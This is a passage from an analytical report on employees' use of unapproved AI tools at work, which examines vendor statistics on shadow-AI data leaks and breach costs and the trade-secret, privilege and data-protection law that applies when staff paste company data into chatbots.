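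Most of these workers seem to want the salary. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) says the main aim is to raise money and describes espionage and extortion as outliers. Chukwu (2026), in *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*, written for the security company Critical Start, argues that the scheme has since grown from salary fraud into a proven insider threat, and that security departments as well as personnel should now check identities. Both accounts can be true, because a worker who came for the salary still has insider access and may use it once the employer becomes suspicious.

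In July 2025 a US federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping workers abroad appear to be in the United States. She kept company laptops running at her home for them, in a scheme that reached more than 300 American companies. The charges were fraud, identity theft and money laundering, none of which depended on AI.

Reliance on AI is a weak warning sign by itself. Honest programmers also use Claude for much of their code, and a manager who sees good work arrive on time has little reason to ask who wrote it. The employer can learn more by checking who appears on camera, where the laptop goes and whose bank account receives the pay. A false worker who does the job through a personal AI account also sends the employer's code to the AI provider, so the company may lose control of the same files to both the worker and the provider.

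## What the incident data show about frequency and cost

Individual cases show what can go wrong when employees hand work to AI tools, but not how often it happens or what it costs. For those figures, companies and journalists mostly rely on annual reports that sellers of security products and services publish or pay for. Each report counts something different, and none measures how often an employee's use of AI led to harm or what that harm cost.

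### More AI events, a smaller share of misuse breaches

Verizon collects records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Its 2026 report covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, which seriously limits what it can show about AI. According to Netskope (2026), which sells cloud-security software, fewer than 1% of its customers used the coding agent Claude Code in mid-2025, and 75% did a year later. Verizon's AI figures are therefore mostly about chatbots.

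Verizon found that 45% of employees were regular AI users on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It counts anyone who accessed an AI service at least once in 15 days as a regular user, so the figure includes light users. Among AI users, 67% used accounts that did not belong to the company, down from 72%. If these percentages apply equally to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used AI through such accounts still rose from about 11% to about 30%.

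Shadow AI also became the third most common non-malicious insider action in the DLP data, after its share of events rose fourfold. Verizon does not give the earlier count. Its chart of the events' destinations covers about 4.3 million, and its chart of data sent to generative AI tools covers 858,440. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, AI tools accounted for about a fifth of the events, compared with perhaps a twentieth the year before.

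Source code was the most common type of data by a wide margin, followed by images and structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of events, which would be about 27,000 uploads if the percentage refers to the AI events. DLP software can recognise code more easily than a negotiating position, so the ranking may partly reflect what its rules can detect. Verizon also found that more than 15% of users at the average company had installed an unauthorised AI browser extension.

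The data on confirmed breaches are much less alarming. Verizon classed 766 of its 22,624 breaches, or 3.4%, as privilege misuse, in which an insider deliberately uses legitimate access in a way the employer forbids. The share shown on the covers of its last three reports fell from 8% to 7% to 3%.

Convenience was the most common motive, at 60%, ahead of money at 33%. Verizon gives the example of an employee who wants to work from home and emails company data to a personal account. This counts as misuse, but the employee is a non-malicious insider doing much the same thing as an analyst who pastes a customer's orders into a personal chatbot. The motive figures call for some caution because Verizon's chart of who committed the misuse covers only 89 of the 766 breaches, which suggests that Verizon knew little about many of the others.

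Mistakes caused 1,750 breaches, more than twice as many as misuse. The most common mistakes were sending data to the wrong recipient, leaving a data store open to the internet and losing something. Verizon's chapters on misuse and on errors do not give the number of breaches that involved an AI tool.

### Why events can soar while breaches fall

If the analyst pastes the order table into a personal ChatGPT account, the company's DLP software records an event within seconds, provided it has a suitable rule. Verizon counts the paste as a breach only if the employer notices the alert and decides that somebody unauthorised received the data, and the case then reaches one of Verizon's contributors with enough detail to pass a quality check. Most employers probably warn the analyst and close the alert. Recorded events therefore grow roughly in line with AI use, while breach counts grow only when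 somebody investigates and reports more cases.

The number of recorded events also depends on how the monitoring software is set up. A company that writes its first rule for AI websites in March may record thousands of events in April even if its staff behave as they did before. If the rule blocks an upload, the company records an event but loses no data.

The falling share of misuse breaches is a separate matter, because a share can fall while the number rises.

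In a hypothetical dataset, 700 of 10,000 breaches are misuse, or 7%. The next year, 770 of 22,000 are misuse. Misuse's share of breaches has halved to 3.5%, but the number of misuse breaches has risen by 10%.

Something similar may have happened in the real data. This year's report counted 766 misuse breaches. Misuse made up 7% of breaches the previous year, so the number of misuse breaches fell if the previous report covered more than about 10,900 breaches in total, and rose if it covered fewer. Verizon says that its total increased significantly this year and that it improved its bulk collection of data on extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs. Those additions are almost all attacks by outsiders, so they reduce the insider share regardless of how employees behave.

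Changes in who contributes data affect both series. Verizon attributes some of the decline in misuse to these changes and to how well contributors can detect and report malicious insiders. If a firm that specialises in investigating dishonest employees stops contributing, misuse appears to fall. Verizon's stated margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, does not reflect these effects because it covers only random sampling error.

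DLP data have a similar weakness. Verizon notes that its non-incident data, which include DLP records, usually come from fewer sources than its breach data. A new contributor with many software companies as customers would raise the share of source code. Verizon tries to weight the records so that each organisation counts equally. This reduces the problem but cannot make up for types of company missing from the data.

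The 858,440 AI events and the 766 misuse breaches come from different sets of companies, and nobody has traced one to the other, so their ratio of about one breach per 1,100 events is not the rate at which AI events lead to breaches. Verizon's data are good evidence that employees are sending more work data to AI tools, but weaker evidence that little harm has followed, because harm that nobody noticed would not appear in them.

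### Rebuilding the $19.5 million

The most widely quoted cost figure for insider risk is $19.5 million a year for each organisation. It comes from Ponemon Institute, whose researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), the sponsor's announcement, says that the interviews took two months and ended in September 2025. The total is the number of incidents of each type at an average firm, multiplied by the average cost of one incident:

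| Type of incident | Incidents per firm in a year | Average cost of one | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or mistakes | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10,310,077 |
| Malicious insiders | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4,675,387 |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4,465,049 |
| All | 25.4 | about $766,000 | $19,450,513 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 25.4 incidents per organisation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Ponemon Institute reports analysing 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, which is about 21 each. At the same average cost, 21 incidents would come to about $16.2 million. The institute's summary does not explain the difference. It also describes $4.7 million as the average cost "per" malicious incident, when that is the cost of all such incidents in a year. This wording makes a malicious incident look six times as expensive as the study found.

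The choice of organisations has a larger effect. Every organisation in the sample had already had an insider incident, so the $19.5 million is an average for firms with a known problem and a poor basis for budgeting at firms in general. PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026), a survey of the consultancy's clients in Britain, found that 33% had had an insider-related incident in the past 12 months. If the same were true of firms generally, and the other two thirds had no such costs, the average for all firms would be nearer $6.5 million. This is a rough illustration, since the two surveys probably define an incident differently.

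The figures for small organisations are particularly hard to believe. Those with fewer than 500 staff reported an average of $8.9 million a year, or more than $17,800 per employee. Those with more than 75,000 staff reported $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee. Some costs are fixed, so small firms should pay more per head, but a typical firm of 400 people cannot lose $8.9 million every year and survive for long.

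The cost also includes money that firms spend on security products. Technology makes up 30% of the total, and Ponemon includes licences and the depreciation of software and hardware used to respond to incidents. A firm that buys more tools will therefore appear to have more expensive incidents. DTEX, which sells such tools, says in its announcement that insider-risk programmes prevent seven incidents a year and avoid $8.2 million in costs. That is almost $1.2 million per prevented incident, about 50% more than the study's average for incidents that occurred.

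**Negligence and shadow AI.** The $10.3 million for negligence covers every kind of carelessness. Ponemon's examples are employees who do not secure their devices, ignore policies on confidential data or forget to install updates. The figure covers an employee who leaves an unlocked laptop on a train as well as one who pastes a contract into a chatbot. Ponemon has not published a separate cost for incidents involving AI.

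Yet the download page for Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) puts the $10.3 million under a heading about "the cost of shadow AI". The page's evidence about AI consists of respondents' descriptions of their own organisations. For example, 92% said that generative AI had changed how employees access and share information. DTEX adds that 73% worried that unauthorised AI use was creating invisible routes for data to leave. Both answers are plausible, but neither measures what AI use cost these organisations.

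The press account *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* (2026) attributes the whole $19.5 million to unmanaged AI accounts, but that total also includes the cost of stolen passwords and of theft by angry employees. According to DTEX, the cost of negligence rose by 17% in a year. Careless use of AI may well be one reason, but slower investigations or higher salaries for security staff could also have raised it, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

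### Whether shadow AI makes a breach more expensive

Unlike the insider study, IBM's breach studies cover shadow AI. Ponemon Institute conducts the research for both, so the two best-known cost figures in this field come from the same researchers. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The researchers interviewed 3,470 people at these organisations and excluded very small and very large breaches. They asked interviewees to mark each type of cost on a number line instead of giving an exact amount, so the results are informed estimates, not accounting records.

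IBM also defines a breach more broadly than Verizon does, because it includes events in which confidential records were "potentially put at risk". An upload of customer data to a public chatbot could count as a breach under IBM's definition even if nobody ever looked at the data.

Newspapers and vendors repeat the claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach. IBM calculated this figure by comparing organisations with a high level of shadow AI, where breaches cost an average of $4.74 million, with those that had a low level or none, where the average was $4.07 million. The comparison is between organisations, so the breaches in the first group need not have involved AI.

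Most companies in the more expensive "high" group probably had a breach with some cause other than shadow AI. The average breach cost for all organisations was $4.44 million. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, about 55% must have been in the "high" group to produce that average. But only 20% of organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, while 69% said they had not had one and 11% were unsure.

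IBM found a much smaller extra cost among organisations whose breach included a shadow AI incident. Their breaches cost $4.63 million on average, $190,000 above the overall figure, a difference IBM rounds to $200,000. A separate analysis of 30 factors put the effect of shadow AI at $200,321.

Even this smaller amount is only an association. IBM examined each of the 30 factors "in isolation", and its published analysis does not compare companies that are alike in size, country and security. Country alone could matter, because the average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $2.51 million in India. If American firms also had more shadow AI, they would raise the average of the "high" group even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of a breach.

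Other factors in the 2025 study show why the differences cannot all be separate effects:

| Factor | High level | Low level or none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security skills shortage | $5.22m | $3.65m | $1.57m |
| Supply chain breach | $4.81m | $4.01m | $0.80m |
| Complex security systems | $4.78m | $4.04m | $0.74m |
| Shadow AI | $4.74m | $4.07m | $0.67m |

Adding up the four cost differences probably overstates their combined effect, because the problems are likely to occur at the same companies. The sum would imply that a company with all four problems pays about $3.8 million more than a company with none, which is most of the cost of an average breach. But a firm that can't hire security staff probably also has complex old systems and little idea of which chatbots its employees use. Banning the chatbots would not remove the other problems and might not save the $670,000.

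The cause could also run the other way. Companies pay for longer investigations after expensive breaches, and investigators who spend months in a company's systems are more likely to find unapproved AI tools than those who briefly examine a cheaper breach.

There are reasons to think some of the extra cost is real, though. Breaches involving shadow AI took six days longer to identify and contain (247 days against 241), as one would expect if a company has to find out which outside services hold its data. They also exposed customers' personal information more often, in 65% of cases against 53% overall, and companies have legal duties to notify people when such data are exposed. IBM suggests that the longer detection and containment times were the likely reason for the higher cost. But six days is a small part of eight months, so the delay seems unlikely to explain much more than the smaller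 estimate.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gave the average as $6 million and treated $4.99 million as the previous year's figure. According to IBM's press release (2026), $6 million is the average for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI. A reader could easily mistake the extra million for the cost of employees' own AI use.

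Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, describes 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, and their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) also reports the 43% figure.

Shadow AI breaches thus cost about $400,000 more than the average breach, up from $190,000 a year earlier. The average includes those breaches, so the gap between them and all other breaches is wider. If the 20% and the 43% are shares of the breached organisations, that gap grew from roughly $240,000 to roughly $700,000. The association is now stronger and based on many more cases, but the same objections apply, because companies with shadow AI incidents may still have weaker security in general.

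The doubling to 43% is hard to interpret because IBM recruits a different set of organisations each year, with similar characteristics but different respondents. Many security departments had barely heard the term "shadow AI" in 2024, so part of the rise may come from respondents who now recognise the problem. The 2025 study also asked whether the organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, not whether shadow AI caused the breach. Verizon's falling share of misuse breaches and IBM's rising share of shadow AI incidents can therefore both be correct. If an organisation lost its customer database to a ransomware gang and also found staff using personal chatbots, Verizon could count an outside attack and IBM a shadow AI incident.

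### 223 violations a month

Netskope inspects web traffic for its customers, and its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* covers October 2024 to October 2025. The average organisation recorded 223 incidents a month in which users sent data to AI apps against company policy, and about 3% of its AI users were responsible. In the top quarter of organisations, the figures were 2,100 incidents a month and 13% of AI users. The data sent were most often source code (42%), regulated data such as health records (32%) and intellectual property (16%).

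Netskope's chart gives 223 as the median, meaning that half of organisations have more incidents and half have fewer. The mean must be higher, because if a quarter of organisations have about 2,100 incidents each, those alone would bring it to at least 525. Netskope also found that half of organisations lack enforceable data rules for AI apps. With no rules to violate, these organisations would record no incidents, so the median presumably leaves them out. Their real number of leaks is unknown, so they can't take 223 as the number to expect.

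Violations doubled over the year, while the number of AI users tripled and the number of prompts rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month. The rate of violations per prompt therefore fell by about two-thirds, from roughly 3.7% to 1.2%.

Netskope reads this as bad news, arguing that many organisations do not detect what their employees send and that the true increase was probably larger. Poor detection surely means that the total is too low, but it explains the fall in the rate only if detection got worse during the year or most of the new use was at companies without rules. The rate may also have fallen for less worrying reasons. Employees who have grown used to AI may ask it about many more harmless things, and the share of AI users with a company-managed account, in which some data are allowed, rose from 25% to 62%. The data fit either reading, and both may be partly right.

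A newer Netskope report shows the same pattern. In the year to July 2026, outgoing violations rose from 44 a week to 69, or about 300 a month, while prompts tripled. *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the sample is a subset of Netskope's customers, so the two Netskope reports may not cover the same companies.

Violations in the other direction grew faster, from 12 to 31 a week. These occur when an AI service returns data that the user or agent should not have, such as when an assistant shows an old salary sheet to a worker who asked about office costs. Netskope links the increase to the spread of the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI tools to company systems. The protocol probably explains part of the increase, but the category also includes source code from an app that the company has approved for general questions and not for programming.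 Some of the increase may therefore come from employees who asked a chatbot for a script, which puts no confidential data at risk.

A year and a half of better company tools has reduced the use of personal AI apps but not ended it. In the July report, 44% of AI users still used personal AI apps, 30% of them exclusively, and the long decline in such use had stopped around March.

Personal cloud apps, such as a private Google Drive, were also a more common route out of the company than AI. In the data to October 2025, 31% of users uploaded data to personal cloud apps each month, while 15% used AI apps at all. Netskope found that 60% of insider incidents involved personal cloud apps. The 15% figure is uncertain, because the July report puts weekly AI use at 34% of users in mid-2025, and weekly use cannot exceed monthly use unless Netskope changed what or whom it counts.

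### What each source counts

The figures cannot be added together or converted into one another. The sources also have different limits, and a reader who knows what a source leaves out can usually tell whether its figure is likely to be too high or too low.

| Source | What it counts | Sample | Who publishes or pays | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches | Incidents with confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party | 22,624 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Verizon, which also carries out paid investigations | Breaches that nobody noticed or reported, and how many insider cases involved AI |
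| Verizon, DLP events | Data sent to AI tools against a DLP rule | 858,440 events from an unstated number of companies | Verizon, with data from its contributors | Whether anyone unauthorised saw the data |
| Ponemon Institute | Insider incidents and their estimated cost | 354 organisations that had a material insider event | DTEX, which sells insider-risk software | The cost at a typical company, or the part due to AI |
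| IBM, 2025 | Estimated cost of breaches, including data only potentially at risk | 600 breached organisations, March 2024 to February 2025 | IBM, which sells security software | Whether shadow AI caused the higher cost |
| IBM, 2026 | Estimated cost of breaches | 602 breached organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | IBM | Whether shadow AI incidents doubled or companies recognised more of them |
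| Netskope | Breaches of customers' own data rules | Its customers, October 2024 to October 2025 | Netskope, which sells the software that detects them | Leaks at companies without rules, and any resulting harm |
| Netskope, July 2026 | Violations in both directions | A subset of its customers, June 2025 to July 2026 | Netskope | Whether the data that came back were confidential |

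## What the law counts as reasonable protection

A company can also lose legal rights when an employee puts its data into an AI tool, and none of the cost studies estimates this loss separately. In the United States and the European Union, the owner of a trade secret can stop others from using it only if they took reasonable care to keep it secret. Privacy law sets a similar standard for companies that hold other people's data. Judges and regulators usually apply both standards after something has gone wrong, and they have decided very few cases about AI assistants.

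### The trade secret test

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps from competitors, such as a formula, a customer list or a method for setting prices. Nobody registers trade secrets, so an owner who sues has to prove that the information was secret and that the owner had protected it.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. Section 1839 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for this area of law, sets two conditions:

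- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Before 2016, the condition on value referred to what "the public" knew. It now refers to what people who could profit from the information know, and those people are mostly competitors. A single paste into a chatbot rarely tells competitors anything, so legal arguments about chatbots are mostly about whether the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.

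Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information must meet three conditions to count as a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The Directive does not list such steps, and Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, an early law-firm guide, found few rulings that explained them. The Directive's introduction says that owners' duty of care includes monitoring how others use the secret. A court deciding whether to grant an early injunction may also consider the owner's protective measures, along with factors such as the secret's value and the other side's conduct.

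US courts also judge measures by the circumstances, although section 1839 does not use that phrase. A well-known example is Posner's (1991) appeals opinion in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Inc. v. DEV Industries, Inc.* Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and gave drawings of the parts to outside manufacturers, who often kept them. A competitor that employed former Rockwell staff had some of the drawings and argued that Rockwell had been careless. The trial judge agreed and ended the case. The appeals court revived it because stricter precautions would have cost Rockwell money and slowed its suppliers, and a jury normally has to weigh that expense and delay against the added protection.

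The lack of a signed confidentiality agreement doesn't always settle whether a company took reasonable measures to protect its information. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described a California case in which Neuron had shown investors and possible partners photographs of the components in a payload. Nobody had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the slides were labeled "Confidential & Proprietary". The court found enough doubt about whether Neuron had taken reasonable measures to leave the question for trial. A company would find it harder to argue that it had an unspoken understanding of confidentiality with a chatbot provider, because the provider's written terms describe what it may do with the data.

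### Trinidad v. OpenAI

Lawyers often cite one decision with unusual facts as proof that typing a secret into ChatGPT ends its legal protection. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, sued OpenAI in July 2025, claiming to have developed several inventions in conversations with ChatGPT, including a companion device called "Soul Shard" and a design for cooperating AI agents. Trinidad alleged that OpenAI had turned them into products such as ChatGPT Agent.

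The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. Judge Jon Tigar found that Trinidad had not described any measures to keep the inventions secret and had necessarily shared them with OpenAI by developing them in ChatGPT. He relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, under which an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the right to it.

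Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of ChatGPT's output. Tigar answered that owning information does not make it secret. Trinidad also argued that a court should not enforce OpenAI's terms because nobody can negotiate them. Tigar answered that Trinidad had disclosed the inventions whether or not the contract was enforceable.

The decision is weak authority against an employer. Trinidad was both the owner and the user, so no employee had broken a rule and there was no company policy to assess. The judge decided the case on the complaint alone, called its theory "highly improbable" and noted that courts had dismissed Trinidad's similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. The opinion also assumes that OpenAI owed no duty of confidentiality, without examining the terms. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

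*Ruckelshaus* itself supports a narrower rule. Monsanto had sent pesticide research data to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court protected the data that Monsanto submitted in the years when the law promised confidentiality, but not the data it submitted without such a promise. The outcome depended on the terms under which the agency received the data, and it would likewise depend on the terms of a consumer or enterprise AI account.

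The Trinidad order is dated 5 January 2026. A Ropes & Gray article puts the ruling in 2025 in its main text and in January 2026 in a footnote. The "25" in the case number, 25-cv-06328, is the year Trinidad sued.

### United States v. Heppner

A second decision, from New York, concerns a different legal rule. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After Heppner received a grand jury subpoena in 2025, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors were not allowed to read them.

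Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that they could. The lawyers had claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers about legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting it:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to decide the point.
2. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
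3. Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of getting legal advice. His lawyers had not told him to use it, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff thought this a closer question, and wrote that Claude might arguably count as a lawyer's assistant if the lawyers had directed its use.

The lawyers also invoked the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

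Rakoff described the privacy policy somewhat too broadly. He cited a version from February 2025, when Anthropic generally did not train on ordinary consumer chats unless the user sent feedback, opted in or triggered a safety review. But the policy did allow disclosure to third parties in connection with litigation, so he would probably have reached the same conclusion anyway.

Neither judge held that sharing a secret with a public AI tool without proper safeguards is legally equivalent to telling the world, although IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) draws that lesson from the two decisions. Heppner's case did not involve trade secrets, and attorney-client privilege works differently. A client usually loses privilege by telling almost any outsider, whereas companies routinely share trade secrets with suppliers and consultants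 without losing protection. *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), from the law firm Venable, warns that even for privilege, commentators have overstated the ruling by reading it to mean that anyone who uses AI automatically loses protection.

Heppner was also giving up a protection that belonged to him, whereas a company's privilege belongs to the company. The US Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that management normally has the power to waive it. It is therefore not clear that an analyst who pastes the company lawyer's memo into a personal chatbot waives the employer's privilege.

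### Rulings that went the other way

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff first ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti decided *Warner v. Gilbarco* in a Michigan federal court. The defendants wanted to see material that the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had prepared for the case with an AI tool. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that Patti refused their request, describing AI programs as "tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading a text to an AI platform ended its protection, almost no modern drafting would be protected.

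The two judges disagreed less than the outcomes suggest. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* explains that Patti applied the federal civil rule, which covers documents prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Rakoff, in a criminal case, followed New York appeals rulings that tie work-product protection to a lawyer's thinking. Patti also held that a person loses the protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, which giving a text to OpenAI does not normally do.

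Later in 2026, a Texas court agreed with Patti in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The judge read the disputed ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that a non-lawyer who shares information with ChatGPT necessarily gives up work-product protection.

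None of these courts ruled on a trade secret, but their reasoning could help an owner, since a judge who regards ChatGPT as a tool may be less likely to find that an employee "disclosed" a formula by typing it in. However, work-product protection depends on whether an opponent is likely to see the text, while trade secret protection also depends on how carefully the owner guarded the secret beforehand. A careless owner could therefore keep work-product protection but lose a trade secret claim.

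### One formula, pasted three ways

National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that employees who paste company secrets into chatbots may be "quietly dismantling" the secrets' legal protection. Whether the secrets lose that protection depends a good deal on what the employer did to safeguard them.

Suppose an equipment supplier sets its prices with a formula that its rivals do not have. An analyst pastes the formula into a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet error. A year later, a salesperson leaves for a rival and takes a copy of the formula. The supplier sues the rival, whose lawyers discover the chat and argue that the formula stopped being secret when the analyst pasted it.

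If the analyst used a consumer account and the supplier had no rule about AI, the rival has a real argument that the supplier's protection was not reasonable, because the provider made no promise of confidentiality to the supplier. A court would also look at the supplier's other measures, such as passwords, labels and the confidentiality clauses in employment contracts. A general clause against revealing company information to outsiders may well cover a chatbot, even if it was written before chatbots were widely known. If managers watched staff use ChatGPT for two years and said nothing, however, a jury could easily conclude that they had accepted it. Many companies could face the argument that they had no AI rule, since about a third of employees in the Melbourne survey reported no policy on generative AI.

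The supplier is in a much better position if it had banned consumer chatbots, blocked them on office computers, trained staff and disciplined offenders, and the analyst pasted the formula from a personal phone anyway. The supplier owns the formula and did not choose to disclose it. An employee's breach of duty does not by itself make the employer's measures unreasonable. Section 1839 lists breach of a duty to maintain secrecy among the improper means of getting a secret, and its definition of misappropriation also covers people who disclose a secret they learned under a duty to protect it. The EU Directive also makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or any other duty not to disclose it. These provisions would protect hardly any owners if every breach proved that the owner's measures were unreasonable.

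*E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher*, a 1970 appeals decision in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) collection of judgments, is the classic American authority on how much care the owner of a trade secret must take. DuPont was building a plant in Texas to make methanol by a secret process. In March 1969 an unknown client paid two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to fly over the site. Because the plant had no roof yet, their 16 photographs could have let an expert work out the process. The Christophers argued that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no rule and betrayed no confidence.

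The court ruled for DuPont. A roof over the unfinished plant would have been an enormous expense to prevent what the judges called a "school boy's trick". They would require reasonable precautions, but wrote that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". A supplier whose analyst pasted a formula into an AI assistant could argue much the same, since it could have prevented this only by searching staff for phones or keeping the formula from the people who set prices.

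The comparison is limited because DuPont faced spies from outside, and the court was applying Texas law 46 years before the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The judges excused DuPont for not guarding against methods it could not have anticipated, but no company in 2026 can say it failed to anticipate ChatGPT. The supplier's case therefore depends heavily on whether the ban was enforced. Many bans may not be, since few workers in Fortune's figures had ever received a warning about AI policy. A written ban that managers never enforce may even hurt the owner, because it proves the managers understood the danger.

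Employers who sue tend to present AI use as the employee's wrongdoing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) discusses Samsung's leak alongside *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, a Connecticut case in which a company's complaint accused a former salesperson of recording confidential calls with an AI transcription tool.

If the analyst used an enterprise account, the supplier can show a contract in which the provider promised to keep the data confidential and not to train on it. IPWatchdog compares this to a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. But it expects courts to consider also which employees could use the tool, what the company allowed them to enter and whether it trained them. A rival could also point to data the provider keeps to detect abuse, and to carelessness inside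 the company. If the assistant lets every employee find the formula by asking about prices, the supplier has poor control over its own staff despite its good contract with the provider.

To win, the supplier has to show both that the formula is still a secret and that the rival misappropriated it. Hiring the salesperson does not prove misappropriation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed such a claim in June, reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

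### Duties to protect other people's data

The analyst's dozen complaint emails may not be trade secrets, but they contain names, addresses and perhaps health details, and the company has legal duties to the people concerned even if the emails have no commercial value. The main rules in the EU and the United States all require protection in proportion to the risk.

| Rule | Who must comply | Standard | Staff and outside providers |
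|---|---|---|---|
| Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and many outside it that serve people there | Security "appropriate to the risk", given current technology, cost and the kind of data | Staff may handle data only on the employer's instructions; Article 28 requires a contract with any provider that processes data for the company |
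| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Most US businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC applies to poor security | No specific rules; the FTC proceeds case by case |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | US finance firms other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and many car dealers | A written security programme that suits the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data | Firms must log and monitor authorised users, and vet, contract with and reassess providers |
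| Security Rule under the US health privacy law, HIPAA | Health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and firms that handle patient data for them | "Reasonable and appropriate" safeguards, given size, cost and the likelihood of harm | Employers must train staff and penalise violations; providers must sign an agreement |

A consumer chatbot account does not meet some of these requirements. When an analyst pastes customer data into a personal account, the employer has no processing contract with the provider. When a hospital employee does the same with patient data, the hospital has no HIPAA agreement with the provider. For personal data, the missing contract can be a violation even if nobody outside the provider sees the text.

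Regulators have been readier than security companies to call a single paste into a chatbot a breach. The Dutch data protection authority warned in August 2024 that staff who enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's rules cause a data breach, citing an employee at a doctor's practice who had entered patients' medical details. Under the GDPR, a company must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. HIPAA similarly presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The factors include who received the data and whether they looked at it. A hospital would struggle to show a low probability if its only record were an alert from its data loss prevention (DLP) software.

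An older FTC case closely resembles shadow AI. A billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on an office computer, which let other LimeWire users download a file with details of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC found LabMD's security unfair to consumers and ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018. The court assumed that the FTC was right about the unfairness but held that an order to be reasonable was too vague to enforce. The FTC can therefore still bring such cases, but its orders have to tell companies more precisely what to do.

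Later FTC cases are a better guide to delegated access. In 2018 Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, gave an executive access to its code repository for a one-day event and never revoked it. In 2020 a hacker got in with the executive's reused password and took data on about 2.5 million customers. In its complaint, the FTC listed the unrevoked access among Drizly's failures. An employee who connects an agent to a mailbox for one report and leaves the connection open creates the same weakness.

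### Blaming the employee

In April 2024, the EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out the defence that a careless employee caused a leak and the company did nothing wrong (case C-741/21). A German lawyer had told juris, a legal-database company, to stop using his data for advertising, but it kept sending him advertising letters. Juris argued that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed instructions.

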